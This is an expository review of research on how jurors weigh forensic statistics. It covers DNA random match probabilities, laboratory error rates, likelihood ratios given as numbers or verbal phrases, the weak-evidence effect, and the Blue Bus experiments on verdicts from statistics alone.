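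| Probability before the match | After a match with an RMP of 4% | After a match with an RMP of 1 in 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 74% | 99.98% |
| 25% | 89% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 96% | 99.998% |

In the 2005 study, Nance and Morris found that the way an expert presents and explains the random match probability can reduce undervaluation without encouraging fallacies that exaggerate the evidence. Most earlier researchers had less success; Faigman and Baglioni's participants, for example, mostly disregarded a Bayesian explanation. The 2005 result also means that jurors' conservatism is not fixed.

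### How laboratory error limits the strength of a match

The figures in the table assume that the laboratory's report is correct. Koehler argues that the jury's evidence is never a match as such, only a report of one, much as an eyewitness's identification is only a report. If the defendant is not the source, a laboratory can still report a match, either because he happens to have the same profile or because it has made a mistake:

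chance of a reported match = RMP + (1 − RMP) × false-positive rate

When the random match probability (RMP) and the laboratory's false-positive rate are both small, the probability that the laboratory reports a match for someone who is not the source of the DNA is very nearly their sum. With an RMP of 1 in 1 billion and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the sum is 0.000000001 + 0.001, or almost exactly 1 in 1,000. If the laboratory never misses a true match, the likelihood ratio is therefore about 1,000 instead of 1 billion.

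| RMP | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | About 999 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 50 | About 50 |

The value of a reported match depends almost entirely on the larger of two rates, the RMP and the false-positive rate. Once the RMP is well below the false-positive rate, testing more loci makes the evidence sound stronger but hardly changes its value. This matters most when there is little other evidence against the defendant. Suppose a million other people could equally well have left the sample. If laboratory error is ignored, an RMP of 1 in 1 billion makes the defendant 99.9% likely to be the source. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 reduces that probability to 0.1%.

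The strength of a match also depends on what the prosecution wants it to prove. In the O.J. Simpson trial, the defence alleged that some of the blood evidence had been planted. Koehler calculates that if a juror sees a 20% chance of this, the probability of a reported match is at least 20% even if Simpson had not been in contact with the crime scene. The likelihood ratio for contact therefore cannot exceed 5, however rare the profile. The same blood can still be very strong evidence that Simpson was its source, because planting blood does not change whose it is. Koehler wants DNA experts to testify only about the source, since their training does not help them judge whether the police framed someone.

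Koehler, Audrey Chia and Samuel Lindsey estimated the false-positive rate using five sets of proficiency tests from 1988 to 1994, in which laboratories compared samples whose true sources the organisers knew. The laboratories falsely reported matches at rates between one in several hundred and one in several thousand. These rates imply likelihood ratios of several hundred to several thousand, which are still strong evidence but far below the millions and billions that experts were giving in court.

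Many DNA experts rejected this approach. Some had testified that a false match was impossible, which the proficiency tests contradict. Others wanted to count only failures of the DNA method itself, not human mistakes such as mislabelling a tube. Koehler answers that a juror needs to know the chance of an error from any cause. He mentions a San Diego rape case in which the laboratory Cellmark reported a false match after switching the defendant's and the victim's reference samples.

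A more serious objection is that an industry-wide average cannot give the chance of a mistake in a particular test. For this reason, the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, called it inappropriate in a 1996 report to combine error rates with match probabilities. Koehler compares the argument to newlyweds ignoring the divorce rate because they love each other. Every laboratory can point to something in its favour, but they cannot all be better than average. Even a laboratory that makes no mistakes in ten tests could have an error rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 tests without a mistake, the upper limit is about 3%.

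Koehler is right that unknown error rates should not be treated as zero, but the industry average may also be wrong for a given laboratory. Thompson notes that errors may cluster in a few bad laboratories, that analysts may take more care than usual when they know they are being tested, and that laboratories sometimes change their procedures after being caught in a mistake. Also, some errors do not incriminate the suspect. If a suspect has type A blood and an analyst mistakes a type O stain for type B, the mistaken result still clears him. The estimates of DNA error that Koehler collected ranged from 0.08% to 4%, which puts the likelihood ratio between 25 and 1,250. These estimates are three decades old, so they are more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a description of laboratories today.

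### Whether jurors take laboratory error into account

A juror who hears both an RMP and an error rate has to combine them, and can go wrong in many ways. Thompson describes a "best guess" strategy, in which people first decide whether a test is probably right. If they think it is, they reason as though it were certainly right, then deduct too little for doubt. The deduction can matter a great deal. If a juror starts with a 10% probability of guilt, and the frequency of the blood type and the false-positive rate are both 1%, the match should raise that probability to 85%. If both rates are 5%, the match should raise it to only 53%.

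In 1995 Koehler, Chia and Lindsey tested whether hearing about laboratory error changes verdicts. The random match probability (RMP) was 1 in 1 billion, and the laboratory error rate was either 2% or 0.1%. Kaye and colleagues report that mock jurors who received only the RMP convicted twice as often as those who received more informative statistics, such as the laboratory's error rate or a single rate covering both error and coincidence. Presenting the RMP alone can therefore mislead people who would have been more cautious if they had known the error rate. This does not show that jurors can combine the two numbers themselves, because the single rate already combined them.

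In *Juror Reactions to DNA Evidence*, Schklar and Diamond (1999) examined how mock jurors combine the random match probability (RMP) with the laboratory's false-positive rate. They gave 219 students a two-page sexual assault case with one of seven versions of the DNA testimony. In one version the RMP was 2 in 100 and the false-positive rate was 1 in 1 billion, and another version reversed the two figures. The chance of a mistaken match is about 2 in 100 in both, so the testimony is equally strong. Students who heard the probabilities separately combined them incorrectly. The students also gave the evidence less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

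Schklar and Diamond argue that such mistakes are only part of the explanation. The students' own beliefs about how often laboratories make errors and people tamper with evidence also affected the weight they gave to the match. A student who thinks there is a 5% chance of tampering should give the match a likelihood ratio of no more than 20 as evidence of guilt, whatever the expert says about the laboratory. If the student's estimate is far too high, that is a mistaken belief about laboratories and the police rather than a failure to reason with probabilities.

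In a 2013 experiment by Nicholas Scurich and Richard John, participants considered the case of a suspect whom police had identified by searching a DNA database. They learned that the error rate was either 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. The lower rate makes the match about 100 times stronger, and in a database case there may be little other evidence to make up for a weak match. But the error rate did not significantly affect verdicts. It changed participants' estimates of the probability of guilt, but by much less than Bayes' rule requires.

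Nance and Morris told some of their mock jurors about a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which reduces the likelihood ratio of the DNA match from 40,000 to about 976. Although this makes the evidence weaker, where the information had any discernible effect, it raised jurors' estimates of guilt and made them more willing to convict.

The background beliefs that Schklar and Diamond found could explain this. Jurors who hear nothing about laboratory error may still assume that some occurs. If a juror had supposed that laboratories get 1 test in 20 wrong, learning that the rate is 1 in 1,000 should make the match count for more. Nance and Morris's result may therefore reflect sensible reasoning by jurors who had assumed a high error rate. To check, researchers would have to ask jurors what error rate they assumed before hearing the testimony.

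This explanation also predicts that learning about error rates should most reduce the weight people give to evidence they already trust. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) found something close to this in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, a study of 897 online participants. Without error information, people trusted fingerprints more than voice comparison. Instructions about error rates reduced the weight they gave to fingerprints, and the researchers concluded that such information is especially important for methods people assume to be highly reliable.

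### Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson's challenge

In 2013 Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson challenged the view that jurors are always conservative. They ran one experiment with undergraduates and another with members of a county jury pool in California. Participants evaluated a hypothetical criminal case with a DNA match, and the researchers varied the probability that the laboratory would falsely report a match. In the jury-pool experiment the random match probability was 1 in 1 trillion, according to Thompson and Newman's *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (2015).

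When the risk of a false report was higher, the participants thought guilt less likely and were less willing to convict. Taken together, their judgments were generally close to what Bayes' rule requires. But when a false report was much more likely than a coincidental match, they gave the DNA evidence too much weight. Thompson and colleagues conclude that people use a variety of strategies, some of them fallacious.

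Jurors who focus on the RMP and allow too little for laboratory error can be expected to overvalue a DNA match. Suppose the RMP is 1 in 1 trillion and laboratories falsely report a match in 1 of every 100 comparisons of DNA from different people. The likelihood ratio is about 100, so a juror who starts at 10% should finish at about 92%. A juror who focuses on the RMP will finish very close to certainty. If the RMP were also 1 in 100, ignoring laboratory error would only double the likelihood ratio, from about 50 to 100.

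Thompson and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found conservatism partly because their models calculated the correct answer as if the laboratory could not make mistakes. A participant who sensibly allowed for error therefore looked conservative.

Thompson and Schumann's ski-mask case shows roughly how much doubt this explanation requires. The average estimate rose from 25% to about 63%, when Bayes' rule gave 93%. A juror who made that smaller change would be reasoning correctly if they believed that examiners falsely match hairs about 18% of the time. That belief is pessimistic but not absurd. Thompson reports that in a national test in the 1970s, more than 20% of crime laboratories identified hair and paint samples inaccurately or incompletely, although not all of these errors would have been false matches.

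In Thompson and Schumann's murder case, the average estimate rose from 10% to only 28% after a match on a blood type that 1% of people have. A juror could justify so small a rise only by believing that the laboratory's false-positive rate was about 28%. In nationwide tests from the 1970s and early 1980s, laboratories misclassified blood between 0.3% and about 6% of the time, depending on the marker system. Doubts about the laboratory could therefore explain much of the shortfall for hair. For blood, the defence attorney's fallacy is a better explanation, because jurors would have had to greatly exaggerate the risk of laboratory error.

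Incomplete models also cannot explain the findings of Schklar and Diamond or of Nance and Morris. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that both pairs of researchers included false reports in their calculations and still found conservatism.

The other objection, that the response scales were too cramped, does apply to those studies, which asked for the probability of guilt on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the correct answer is 99.99%, a participant can easily answer too low but has almost no room to answer too high. If half the participants say 100% and the other half say 90%, the average is 95%, which looks conservative even though half of them have claimed more certainty than the evidence supports.

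Thompson and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, which gives far more room at the extremes, so participants can record that the DNA has made guilt 100 times more certain. Thompson and Newman print a version with 17 statements, ranging from "impossible that he is guilty" through a fifty-fifty chance to "certain to be guilty". The steps in between include 99 chances in 100, 999 in 1,000 and so on up to 9,999,999 in 10 million.

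This logarithmic scale may make jurors look too confident, just as a percentage scale may make them look too cautious. Seven of its 17 statements put the probability of guilt at 99% or more, and people who are unsure how to answer may take the range of options as a hint about what is reasonable. The percentage scale's ceiling also matters much less for weaker evidence. With Nance and Morris's 4% RMP, a juror who starts at 25% should finish at 89%, which leaves room to overestimate, yet jurors still undervalued the match on average. The ceiling matters even less in the two cases from Thompson and Schumann, where the average estimates fell short by 30 percentage points or more.

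The objections therefore weaken the evidence that people give matches too little weight, but don't refute it. They are strongest for DNA with a very small random match probability, because any allowance for error greatly reduces the correct likelihood ratio and the percentage scale leaves the least room to express near-certainty. Most of the early experiments used blood types and other common characteristics, for which the objections are weakest. Thompson and Newman later took into account each participant's own estimates of the chances of coincidence, laboratory error and a frame-up, and found that people gave DNA about the right weight but still undervalued shoeprints.

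If jurors respond too little to differences in the strength of evidence, studies would find both undervaluing and overvaluing. A juror whose probability estimate rises from 20% to 80% on hearing of any match gives every match an effective likelihood ratio of 16. This juror undervalues a blood type that 1% of people share and overvalues a DNA match from a laboratory that falsely reports a match one time in ten. Smith and colleagues and Thompson and colleagues both found that real jurors respond to strength to some extent. But Goodman's students treated 5% and 1% alike, Koehler's participants treated 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 alike, and Scurich and John's participants barely responded to a hundredfold difference in error rates.

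In current casework with a good DNA sample, the RMP is usually far smaller than any plausible rate of laboratory error. Thompson and colleagues found that people overvalue a match under these conditions, so the older evidence of conservatism is a poor reason to leave error rates out of DNA testimony. A juror who has heard only "1 in 1 billion" cannot know that the likelihood ratio may be closer to 1,000. An expert who has a defensible error rate can add it to the RMP and give the jury the combined chance of a mistaken match, so jurors don't have to combine the two numbers themselves, a step that Schklar and Diamond's students got wrong.

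## Experiments on likelihood ratios in numbers and in words

A DNA analyst can quote one combined chance of a mistaken match because two clean profiles either agree or they don't. In most other forensic comparisons, such as between two voice recordings or between a shoe and a print on a floor, similarity is a matter of degree. If an examiner called everything above a cut-off a match, two nearly identical comparisons could get opposite reports, and a print that barely passed would count for as much as a perfect one. An examiner can avoid using a cut-off by giving a likelihood ratio, which works for any degree of similarity.

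Examiners who report a likelihood ratio also stay within their expertise, because they don't have to judge the rest of the case, as they would if they said that the shoe "probably" made the print. The Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales all recommend likelihood ratios.

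Often there is no database from which to calculate one. The examiner then has to judge the ratio from experience, and many guidelines suggest expressing it in words, with or without a number. A verbal scale is a fixed list of phrases, each standing for a range of likelihood ratios. Thompson and Newman set out the one that Britain's Association of Forensic Science Providers published in 2009:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the hypothesis |
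|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Weak or limited |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong |

The boundaries are arbitrary and differ between scales. The English regulator's guidance uses "much more probable" for ratios of 100 to 1,000, while a scale that follows the European network's guideline uses it for 1,000 to 10,000. Values from 30 to 100 count as only moderate support on the British scale, but *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (2026) points out that Lee and Wagenmakers, writing about a related statistical measure, call anything in that range "very strong evidence".

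Morrison and colleagues make the more basic objection that "strong support" is not a likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio in words would be a sentence such as "this print is much more probable if the suspect's shoe made it than if another shoe did". None of the 17 papers they review tested such a sentence, so the discussion of words below applies only to phrases about support.

### When weak support for guilt makes guilt seem less likely

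In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (2013), Martire, Kemp and colleagues tested the British scale on undergraduates and on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. In their first experiment, 494 participants read a summary of a larceny trial with shoeprint evidence against the defendant. The likelihood ratio was 4.5, 450 or 495,000. Some participants read the number and others the matching phrase ("weak or limited", "moderately strong" or "very strong" support).

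Words and numbers changed people's beliefs by roughly similar amounts, but both by far too little. The median effective likelihood ratio was higher for a ratio of 450 than for 4.5, but no higher for 495,000 than for 450, although the evidence was 1,100 times stronger. Eldridge (2019), in *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony*, reports that people in Martire's work undervalued the evidence by a factor of more than 350,000. For a ratio of 495,000, that leaves an effective ratio of about 1.4. A juror who started at 50% would end at 58%, instead of the 99.9998% that Bayes' rule gives for the full ratio.

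The results were odder at the bottom of the scale. Participants who read the number 4.5 thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, while those who read "weak or limited" support thought him less likely to be guilty, according to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the National Association of Science Writers in the United States. This is the weak-evidence effect, in which evidence described as weakly supporting guilt makes people think guilt less likely. In a second experiment, with 411 participants, the shoeprint sometimes pointed towards innocence. Weak support for innocence did not reduce belief in innocence in the same way.

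Martire tried four presentations in a 2014 follow-up about a burglary. The weaker evidence had a ratio of 5.5, and participants learned this from a number, a phrase, a phrase together with the whole scale and its number ranges, or a cross on a line running from one hypothesis to the other. Morrison and colleagues give the share of each group that showed the weak-evidence effect:

| Presentation | Share showing the effect |
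|---|---|
| Phrase alone | 64% |
| Cross on a line | 38% |
| Phrase with the whole scale | 32% |
| Number | 13% |

Martire and colleagues think weak incriminating evidence can help a defendant because jurors expect a prosecutor to bring strong evidence, and infer from weak evidence that nothing better exists. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, built this idea into a mathematical model of how listeners allow for a speaker's motives. In the model, weak evidence backfires only if listeners expect the speaker to try to persuade them and to pick the strongest evidence available.

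Reasoning like this can be sensible. Suppose that investigators find strong evidence against 80% of guilty suspects and only weak evidence against the other 20%. They find strong evidence against 10% of innocent suspects, only weak evidence against 50%, and none against the rest. An innocent suspect is then two and a half times as likely as a guilty one to face only weak evidence, so a juror who hears only weak evidence should lean towards innocence. But the juror is inferring this from what is missing from the rest of the case. The shoeprint still supports guilt, because the ratio of 4.5 already allows for how well the right shoe would normally fit.

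Berger and Stoel (2018), in *Response to "a study of the perception of verbal expressions"*, suspect that jurors who hear "weak support for the prosecution's claim" mistakenly take it to mean that the claim has a low probability of being true. The defence's claim would then have a high probability, and the evidence would seem to favour the defence. The same confusion produces the prosecutor's fallacy, but here it helps the defendant. Berger and Stoel, who work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, conclude that the verbal scale itself may not be at fault, and that experts who use one should always show and define the whole scale.

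The 2014 results give them some support. If disappointed expectations cause the effect, showing jurors the whole scale should strengthen it, because they can see that "weak or limited" is the lowest step. Instead, the scale halved the effect. But someone who mistakes weak support for low probability should make the same mistake about weak support for innocence, and Martire's participants did not. Expectations can explain that asymmetry if jurors expect strong evidence from a prosecutor but not from a defendant, who has nothing to prove. Researchers could separate the two accounts by telling some mock jurors that the examiner works for the court and reports every comparison, whatever the result. If expectations cause the effect, it should be smaller among those jurors.

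Carelessness probably accounts for some of the effect too. No expert in Thompson and Newman's experiment called the evidence weak, but about 7% of participants still lowered their estimates of guilt after hearing it. Even when the evidence was very strong, 3.7% did. The 13% who showed the effect with a plain number are not far above these rates.

### The same numbers for DNA and for a shoeprint

Thompson and Newman wanted to know why mock jurors in one study had given DNA evidence about the right weight while Martire's participants had almost ignored a shoeprint. The studies differed in the type of evidence, how the expert expressed its strength, and how participants gave their answers. Thompson and Newman varied all three in one experiment with 541 online participants in the United States.

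The case was a sexual assault in the victim's home. The police suspected a man who had been near the scene, but he did not fit the victim's first description and had a plausible alibi. The attacker had left either DNA on a bathroom tap or a shoeprint on a freshly waxed floor. Participants first learned that the laboratory's comparison was inconclusive, and 3.6% of them voted guilty. They then had to suppose that the comparison had instead incriminated the suspect. In the weaker version, the expert gave an RMP of 1 in 100, a likelihood ratio of 100, or the phrase "moderate support". In the stronger version, the expert gave an RMP of 1 in 1 million, a likelihood ratio of 1 million, or the phrase "very strong support".

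The conviction rate rose to 24% with DNA and 10% with a shoeprint, although the experts had used the same figures for both. Thompson and Newman report that verdicts varied with the strength of the DNA evidence in all three formats, but with the strength of the shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave an RMP. The DNA finding is less secure than it sounds, because when they tested each format separately, with DNA and shoeprint cases pooled, the strength of the evidence made a significant difference to verdicts only for RMPs.

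The pattern is clearer in participants' odds of guilt. When the expert gave a random match probability for a shoeprint, the average effective likelihood ratio was 1.7 in the weaker version and 11.1 in the stronger one. When the expert gave a likelihood ratio instead, the average was 4.4 for a ratio of 100 and 1.3 for a ratio of 1 million. The higher ratio should have had the larger effect, but this difference could be due to chance.

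To judge whether people gave the evidence too little weight, Thompson and Newman asked them how likely an innocent man was to face a false match from each of three causes. They put each person's answers into this formula:

likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ [F + (1 − F) × (M + (1 − M) × E)]

F is the chance that someone framed him, M is the chance of a coincidental match, and E is the chance that the laboratory wrongly reports a match. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of these things happens. A participant who puts the chance of a frame-up at 1 in 1,000, coincidence at 1 in 1 million and laboratory error at 1 in 100 should give the evidence a likelihood ratio of about 91. Half the participants used a logarithmic scale on which each step is roughly a tenfold change in the odds, and on that scale this participant should move up two steps.

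For DNA, participants moved up 2.1 steps on average, and the shortfall from the model could have been due to chance. For shoeprints, they moved up 0.9 steps and fell about 1.5 steps short, a factor of 30. Doubts about the expert's figure cannot explain this, because the model already used the participants' own estimates of error. Thompson and Newman suggest that people also consider how credible a type of evidence is. Television dramas treat DNA as proof of identity, and the news has reported on innocent people DNA has freed, whereas shoes are mass-produced. When the expert gave a DNA profile an RMP of 1 in 100, participants on average put the chance of a coincidental match just below 1 in 1,000, so they considered the DNA evidence stronger than the expert did.

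The good fit for DNA depended on the logarithmic scale. Participants who wrote down odds gave the DNA evidence a median effective likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with the model's median of 98. It is unclear which method better reflects what people believe, but with both, participants gave DNA more weight than a shoeprint with the same statistic.

Participants also judged whether certain statements were correct interpretations of the testimony. Two of the statements contained the source probability error. These are the shares who accepted each one as correct:

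| Statement (weaker version) | Expert gave a likelihood ratio | Expert gave an RMP | Expert gave a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DNA is 100 times more likely to be the defendant's than a random person's | 91% | 57% | 18% |
| There is only one chance in 100 that the DNA came from anyone else | 62% | 75% | 16% |

People tended to accept whichever statement sounded most like the expert's own, and they confidently rated their understanding at 6 out of 7 on average. Participants given phrases had heard no number, so they could easily reject a statement containing one, and their low figures therefore don't establish an advantage for words. In a similar test by Bali and colleagues in 2021, 84% of participants who had read phrases failed to spot the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 93% for likelihood ratios and 74% for random match probabilities.

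Participants who accepted the source probability error but not the defence attorney's fallacy convicted more often than those who accepted only the defence attorney's fallacy (32% versus 3%). The errors may have influenced their verdicts, or participants may have accepted the statements that supported the verdict they already favoured.

### A possible threshold and no best format

Morrison and colleagues set out to learn which format jurors understand best. Eleven of their 17 papers measured sensitivity, and nearly all of these found that people gave more weight to stronger evidence, whatever the format. But the experiments that tested several values, or only high ones, suggest that people may be responding to a single threshold:

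| Experiment | Ratios that participants treated about alike |
|---|---|
| Martire and colleagues (2013) | 450 and 495,000 |
| Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) | 5,500 and 5.5 million |
| Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) | 5 and 55; also 550, 5,500 and 550,000 |

In the 2023 experiment, participants gave more weight to the three higher ratios than to the two lower ones. Morrison and colleagues therefore suggest that the weight people give to evidence rises once, somewhere between ratios of 100 and 450, and otherwise changes little. If they are right, jurors treat forensic evidence as either impressive or unimpressive, and a ratio of 1,000 has the same effect on them as a ratio of 1 billion.

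Morrison and colleagues noticed this pattern after the fact, in a handful of experiments, and nobody has yet tested it directly. According to slides on the US Department of Justice's website, Martire's early findings of insensitivity "have not generalized". Many later studies did find sensitivity, but most of them compared a ratio of 100 or less with one far above 450. They would find sensitivity whether people respond to every increase or only to the jump.

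Studies of phrases have had similar results. Eldridge describes studies in which people treated "weak" and "limited" as interchangeable, and did the same with "strong", "very strong" and "extremely strong". This may be partly because they had not seen the whole scale. But in a study of 14 people who did see a whole scale, interpretations still varied widely.

People can usually rank large numbers when they see them side by side. In one experiment in Thompson, Grady and colleagues (2018), *Perceived strength of forensic scientists' reporting statements about source conclusions*, lay people chose the stronger of two statements. Of those who compared random match probabilities (RMPs), 18% wrongly thought that 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million. Jurors, however, normally hear only one number and have nothing to compare it to.

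No format led people to give the evidence nearly as much weight as Bayes' rule requires. Evidence with a ratio of 1 million often had a median effective ratio below 10. Bali and colleagues showed the same people evidence with a supposed ratio of 100 in all three formats, and the median was below 10 each time. Adding an updating chart did not help on this measure either. In Nance and Morris's 2005 study, the median effective ratio was 7.0 both for jurors who heard only the likelihood ratio and for those who also saw a chart.

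Expressing likelihood ratios as numbers reduces the weak-evidence effect, and expressing them as phrases may reduce the prosecutor's fallacy. However, the evidence about phrases comes largely from tests in which people agreed with familiar-sounding statements. Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research does not show which format is best. They still want future experiments to focus on numerical ratios, because a phrase such as "strong support" gets its only definite meaning from the range of numbers a scale assigns to it.

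The choice of format may matter less in practice than these experiments suggest. *Current state*, a 2026 review about DNA transfer, describes a study in which Bali and Martire gave people an entire expert report instead of a short extract. The readers' assessments did not differ significantly whether the conclusion was an RMP, a likelihood ratio, a phrase or a flat statement about the source, but other features of the report did appear to matter.

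### Explaining the ratio to jurors

In nearly all of these experiments, participants received a likelihood ratio without any explanation, though a real expert would probably explain what it meant. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, filmed an expert testifying about a voice recording and added an explanation to some versions. The expert gave a ratio of 30 or 3,000, and the rest of the case made the suspect seem either more or less likely to be the speaker.

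Participants gave more weight to 3,000 than to 30, but most gave both too little. Many had started at even odds, where the correct answer and the prosecutor's fallacy coincide. Without the ambiguous answers from this group, the results were:

| | With explanation (232 people) | Without explanation (272 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight equal to the expert's ratio | 7 (3%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| Answer consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 (13%) | 47 (17%) |

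The explanation may have helped a few people use the ratio correctly, but 97% still did not. The difference in how often people committed fallacies is small enough to be due to chance, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that the explanation improved understanding.

Flaws in the explanation could account for this. Its first worked example started from even odds, so the final odds equalled the likelihood ratio, which is what someone committing the prosecutor's fallacy believes. The example also used a ratio of 4, leaving participants to work out what 30 or 3,000 would mean. A better explanation would use the ratio from the case and start from odds well away from even. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* similarly recommends that reports include a short table showing how the ratio would change several prior odds.

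Some participants may also have understood the ratio but not believed it. Those who had a higher opinion of the expert and the method gave the evidence more weight, which is reasonable. Morrison and colleagues suggest asking future participants what odds they hold, and also what odds they would hold if they applied Bayes' rule to the expert's figure, which is the only one of the two questions that tests understanding.

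### Judges, lawyers and forensic scientists

Legal training does not remove these problems. In 1998 Taroni and Aitken showed people twelve extracts from real trial transcripts, three of which contained the prosecutor's fallacy. Criminal-justice professionals accepted the fallacious statements as correct 15% of the time, compared with 32% for students of forensic science and 69% for students of forensic medicine. However, the extracts were about RMPs, not likelihood ratios.

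Van Straalen and colleagues tested criminal-justice professionals on fingerprint reports in 2020, and professionals and students in 2023. When the report gave a likelihood ratio of 5 million, 40% to 42% agreed that there was more than a 50% chance that the mark belonged to the suspect, compared with 31% when it used the phrase "extremely strong" support. Agreeing is not necessarily a fallacy, because with a ratio of 5 million the statement is true if the prior odds against the suspect being the source were less than 5 million to 1. The results show that professionals, like jurors, can respond differently to a number and to the phrase meant to be its equivalent.

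Courts have made mistakes about likelihood ratios in published rulings. Morrison and colleagues call *R v T* (2010) an "infamous" example, in which the Court of Appeal for England and Wales objected to a shoe-mark examiner's use of them. Berger and Stoel write that until fairly recently most forensic scientists did not understand the concept of evidential strength. When Martire and colleagues asked handwriting examiners how common particular handwriting features are, the examiners' estimates were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. An examiner without a database must build a likelihood ratio from estimates like these, so jurors may have good reason to give such a ratio less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

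## Experiments on verdicts from statistics alone

A juror can give a piece of evidence the weight that Bayes' rule requires and still refuse to base a verdict on it. The standard example is the Blue Bus case. A bus hits someone at night and drives off, and nobody sees its colour. The Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on that road, and one other company runs the rest. Without other evidence, the chance that a blue bus was responsible is 80%. American civil juries decide most cases on the preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers usually take to mean that a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. By that standard the victim should win, but most people are unwilling to hold the company liable.

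Now suppose that the two companies run equally many buses, and that a witness who gets the colour right 80% of the time says the bus was blue. The probability is again 80%, but people are much more willing to find against the company. (The companies have to be the same size for the comparison to work. If Blue ran 80% of the buses and the witness also said "blue", the probability would be 94%.)

Courts have shown the same reluctance. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), the lawsuit behind the hypothetical, a bus had forced a woman's car off the road at night. Her case relied on the defendant's exclusive franchise to run a bus line on that street. The highest court in Massachusetts held that favourable odds were not enough.

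### Mrs Prob's dog

The psychologist Gary Wells based a set of experiments on the puzzle in 1992. Mock jurors read that a bus had swerved and killed a dog belonging to Mrs Prob, who was colour-blind and could not tell whether the bus was blue or grey. She sued the Blue Bus Company. The rest of the evidence differed between groups. The theses *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (Niedermeier, 1999) and *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) describe the main versions.

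| Version | Evidence against the Blue Bus Company |
|---|---|
| Traffic | It owns 80% of the buses and accounts for 80% of the bus traffic on the road |
| Weigh station | An attendant ten minutes' drive away logged a "blue bus" ten minutes before the accident, and his entries are right 80% of the time |
| Tyre tracks | Tracks at the scene match 8 of its 10 buses and 2 of the Grey Bus Company's 10 |
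| Official's belief | An official believes that a blue bus killed the dog, based on a track-matching method that is right 80% of the time |

Participants who read about the tyre tracks and those who read about the official's belief both put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80%. But fewer than 20% of the tyre-track group found the company liable, compared with nearly 70% of the other group. The weigh-station log likewise led to far more liability verdicts than the traffic figures did. Psychologists use the term "Wells effect" for people's reluctance to find a party liable on statistics alone, even when they rate the probability of liability high.

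Many models of jury decisions assume that jurors revise a probability as each piece of evidence arrives, then compare the final figure with a threshold. Wells pointed out that his participants all had the same threshold, because they had the same instructions about the preponderance of the evidence. Since both groups also gave about the same probability, they should have reached about the same verdicts. Some jurors may have privately demanded more than 50%, but if most had wanted 90%, few in either group would have found against the company.

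The threshold models may still be compatible with these results. Participants could take the 80% figure almost directly from the testimony, so they may have repeated it without believing it. Their verdicts would then be a better guide to their beliefs than their estimates were.

### Imagining the other bus

Wells himself proposed that evidence affects a verdict only if its truth depends on what happened. If a grey bus killed the dog, the official who believed it was blue was wrong. The tyre-track evidence would still be correct, because the tracks match eight blue buses and two grey ones whichever bus was there.

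Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, tested this explanation against several others. One was that jurors prefer to rely on a human's opinion, but Tripp reports that they accepted a computer program's conclusion just as readily. Whether witnesses stated a conclusion also made no significant difference. The explanation with the most consistent support was that jurors are reluctant to rule against a defendant when they can easily imagine that the defendant was not responsible.

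The researchers compared complete matches with partial ones to vary how easily jurors could picture a grey bus hitting the dog. This was easier in the complete version, where the tracks fully matched eight blue buses and two grey ones. In the partial version, the tracks imperfectly matched one bus from each company, and the test gave an 80% chance that the blue one had made them. In another experiment, a defence lawyer asked whether a second bus could have driven through later and covered the guilty bus's tracks with its own. The official agreed that this was possible but had seen no sign of it. This made participants much less willing to find the company liable, although their probability estimates did not change. Wells's explanation does not predict this, because the official's conclusion was the same with and without the lawyer's question.

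Niedermeier repeated the comparison between complete and partial matches in two experiments for the 1999 dissertation. The samples were small, with 30 students in the first comparison and 60 in the second.

| | Complete match: average probability | Complete match: found liable | Partial match: average probability | Partial match: found liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niedermeier and colleagues | About 80% | 25% | About 80% | 47% |
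| Niedermeier, 30 students | 74% | 21% | 83% | 64% |
| Niedermeier, 60 students | 76% | 14% | 72% | 52% |

The difference in verdicts is consistent, but imagination is less clearly the cause. In the dissertation, the official in the partial version also concluded that a blue bus had killed the dog, while the one in the complete version drew no conclusion. Wells's explanation therefore predicts the same result.

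Niedermeier also asked participants how easily they could think of a way that another company's vehicle might have been responsible, and their answers fit the theory only loosely. Among the 60 students, answers did not differ significantly between the two versions, although one version produced almost four times as many liability verdicts. In another experiment, with 141 students, the tracks matched 95 blue cabs and five others. Participants found it much easier to imagine another culprit when the five cabs belonged to five companies than when they all belonged to one, but their verdicts hardly differed. Niedermeier thinks the wording of the question may explain the poor fit.

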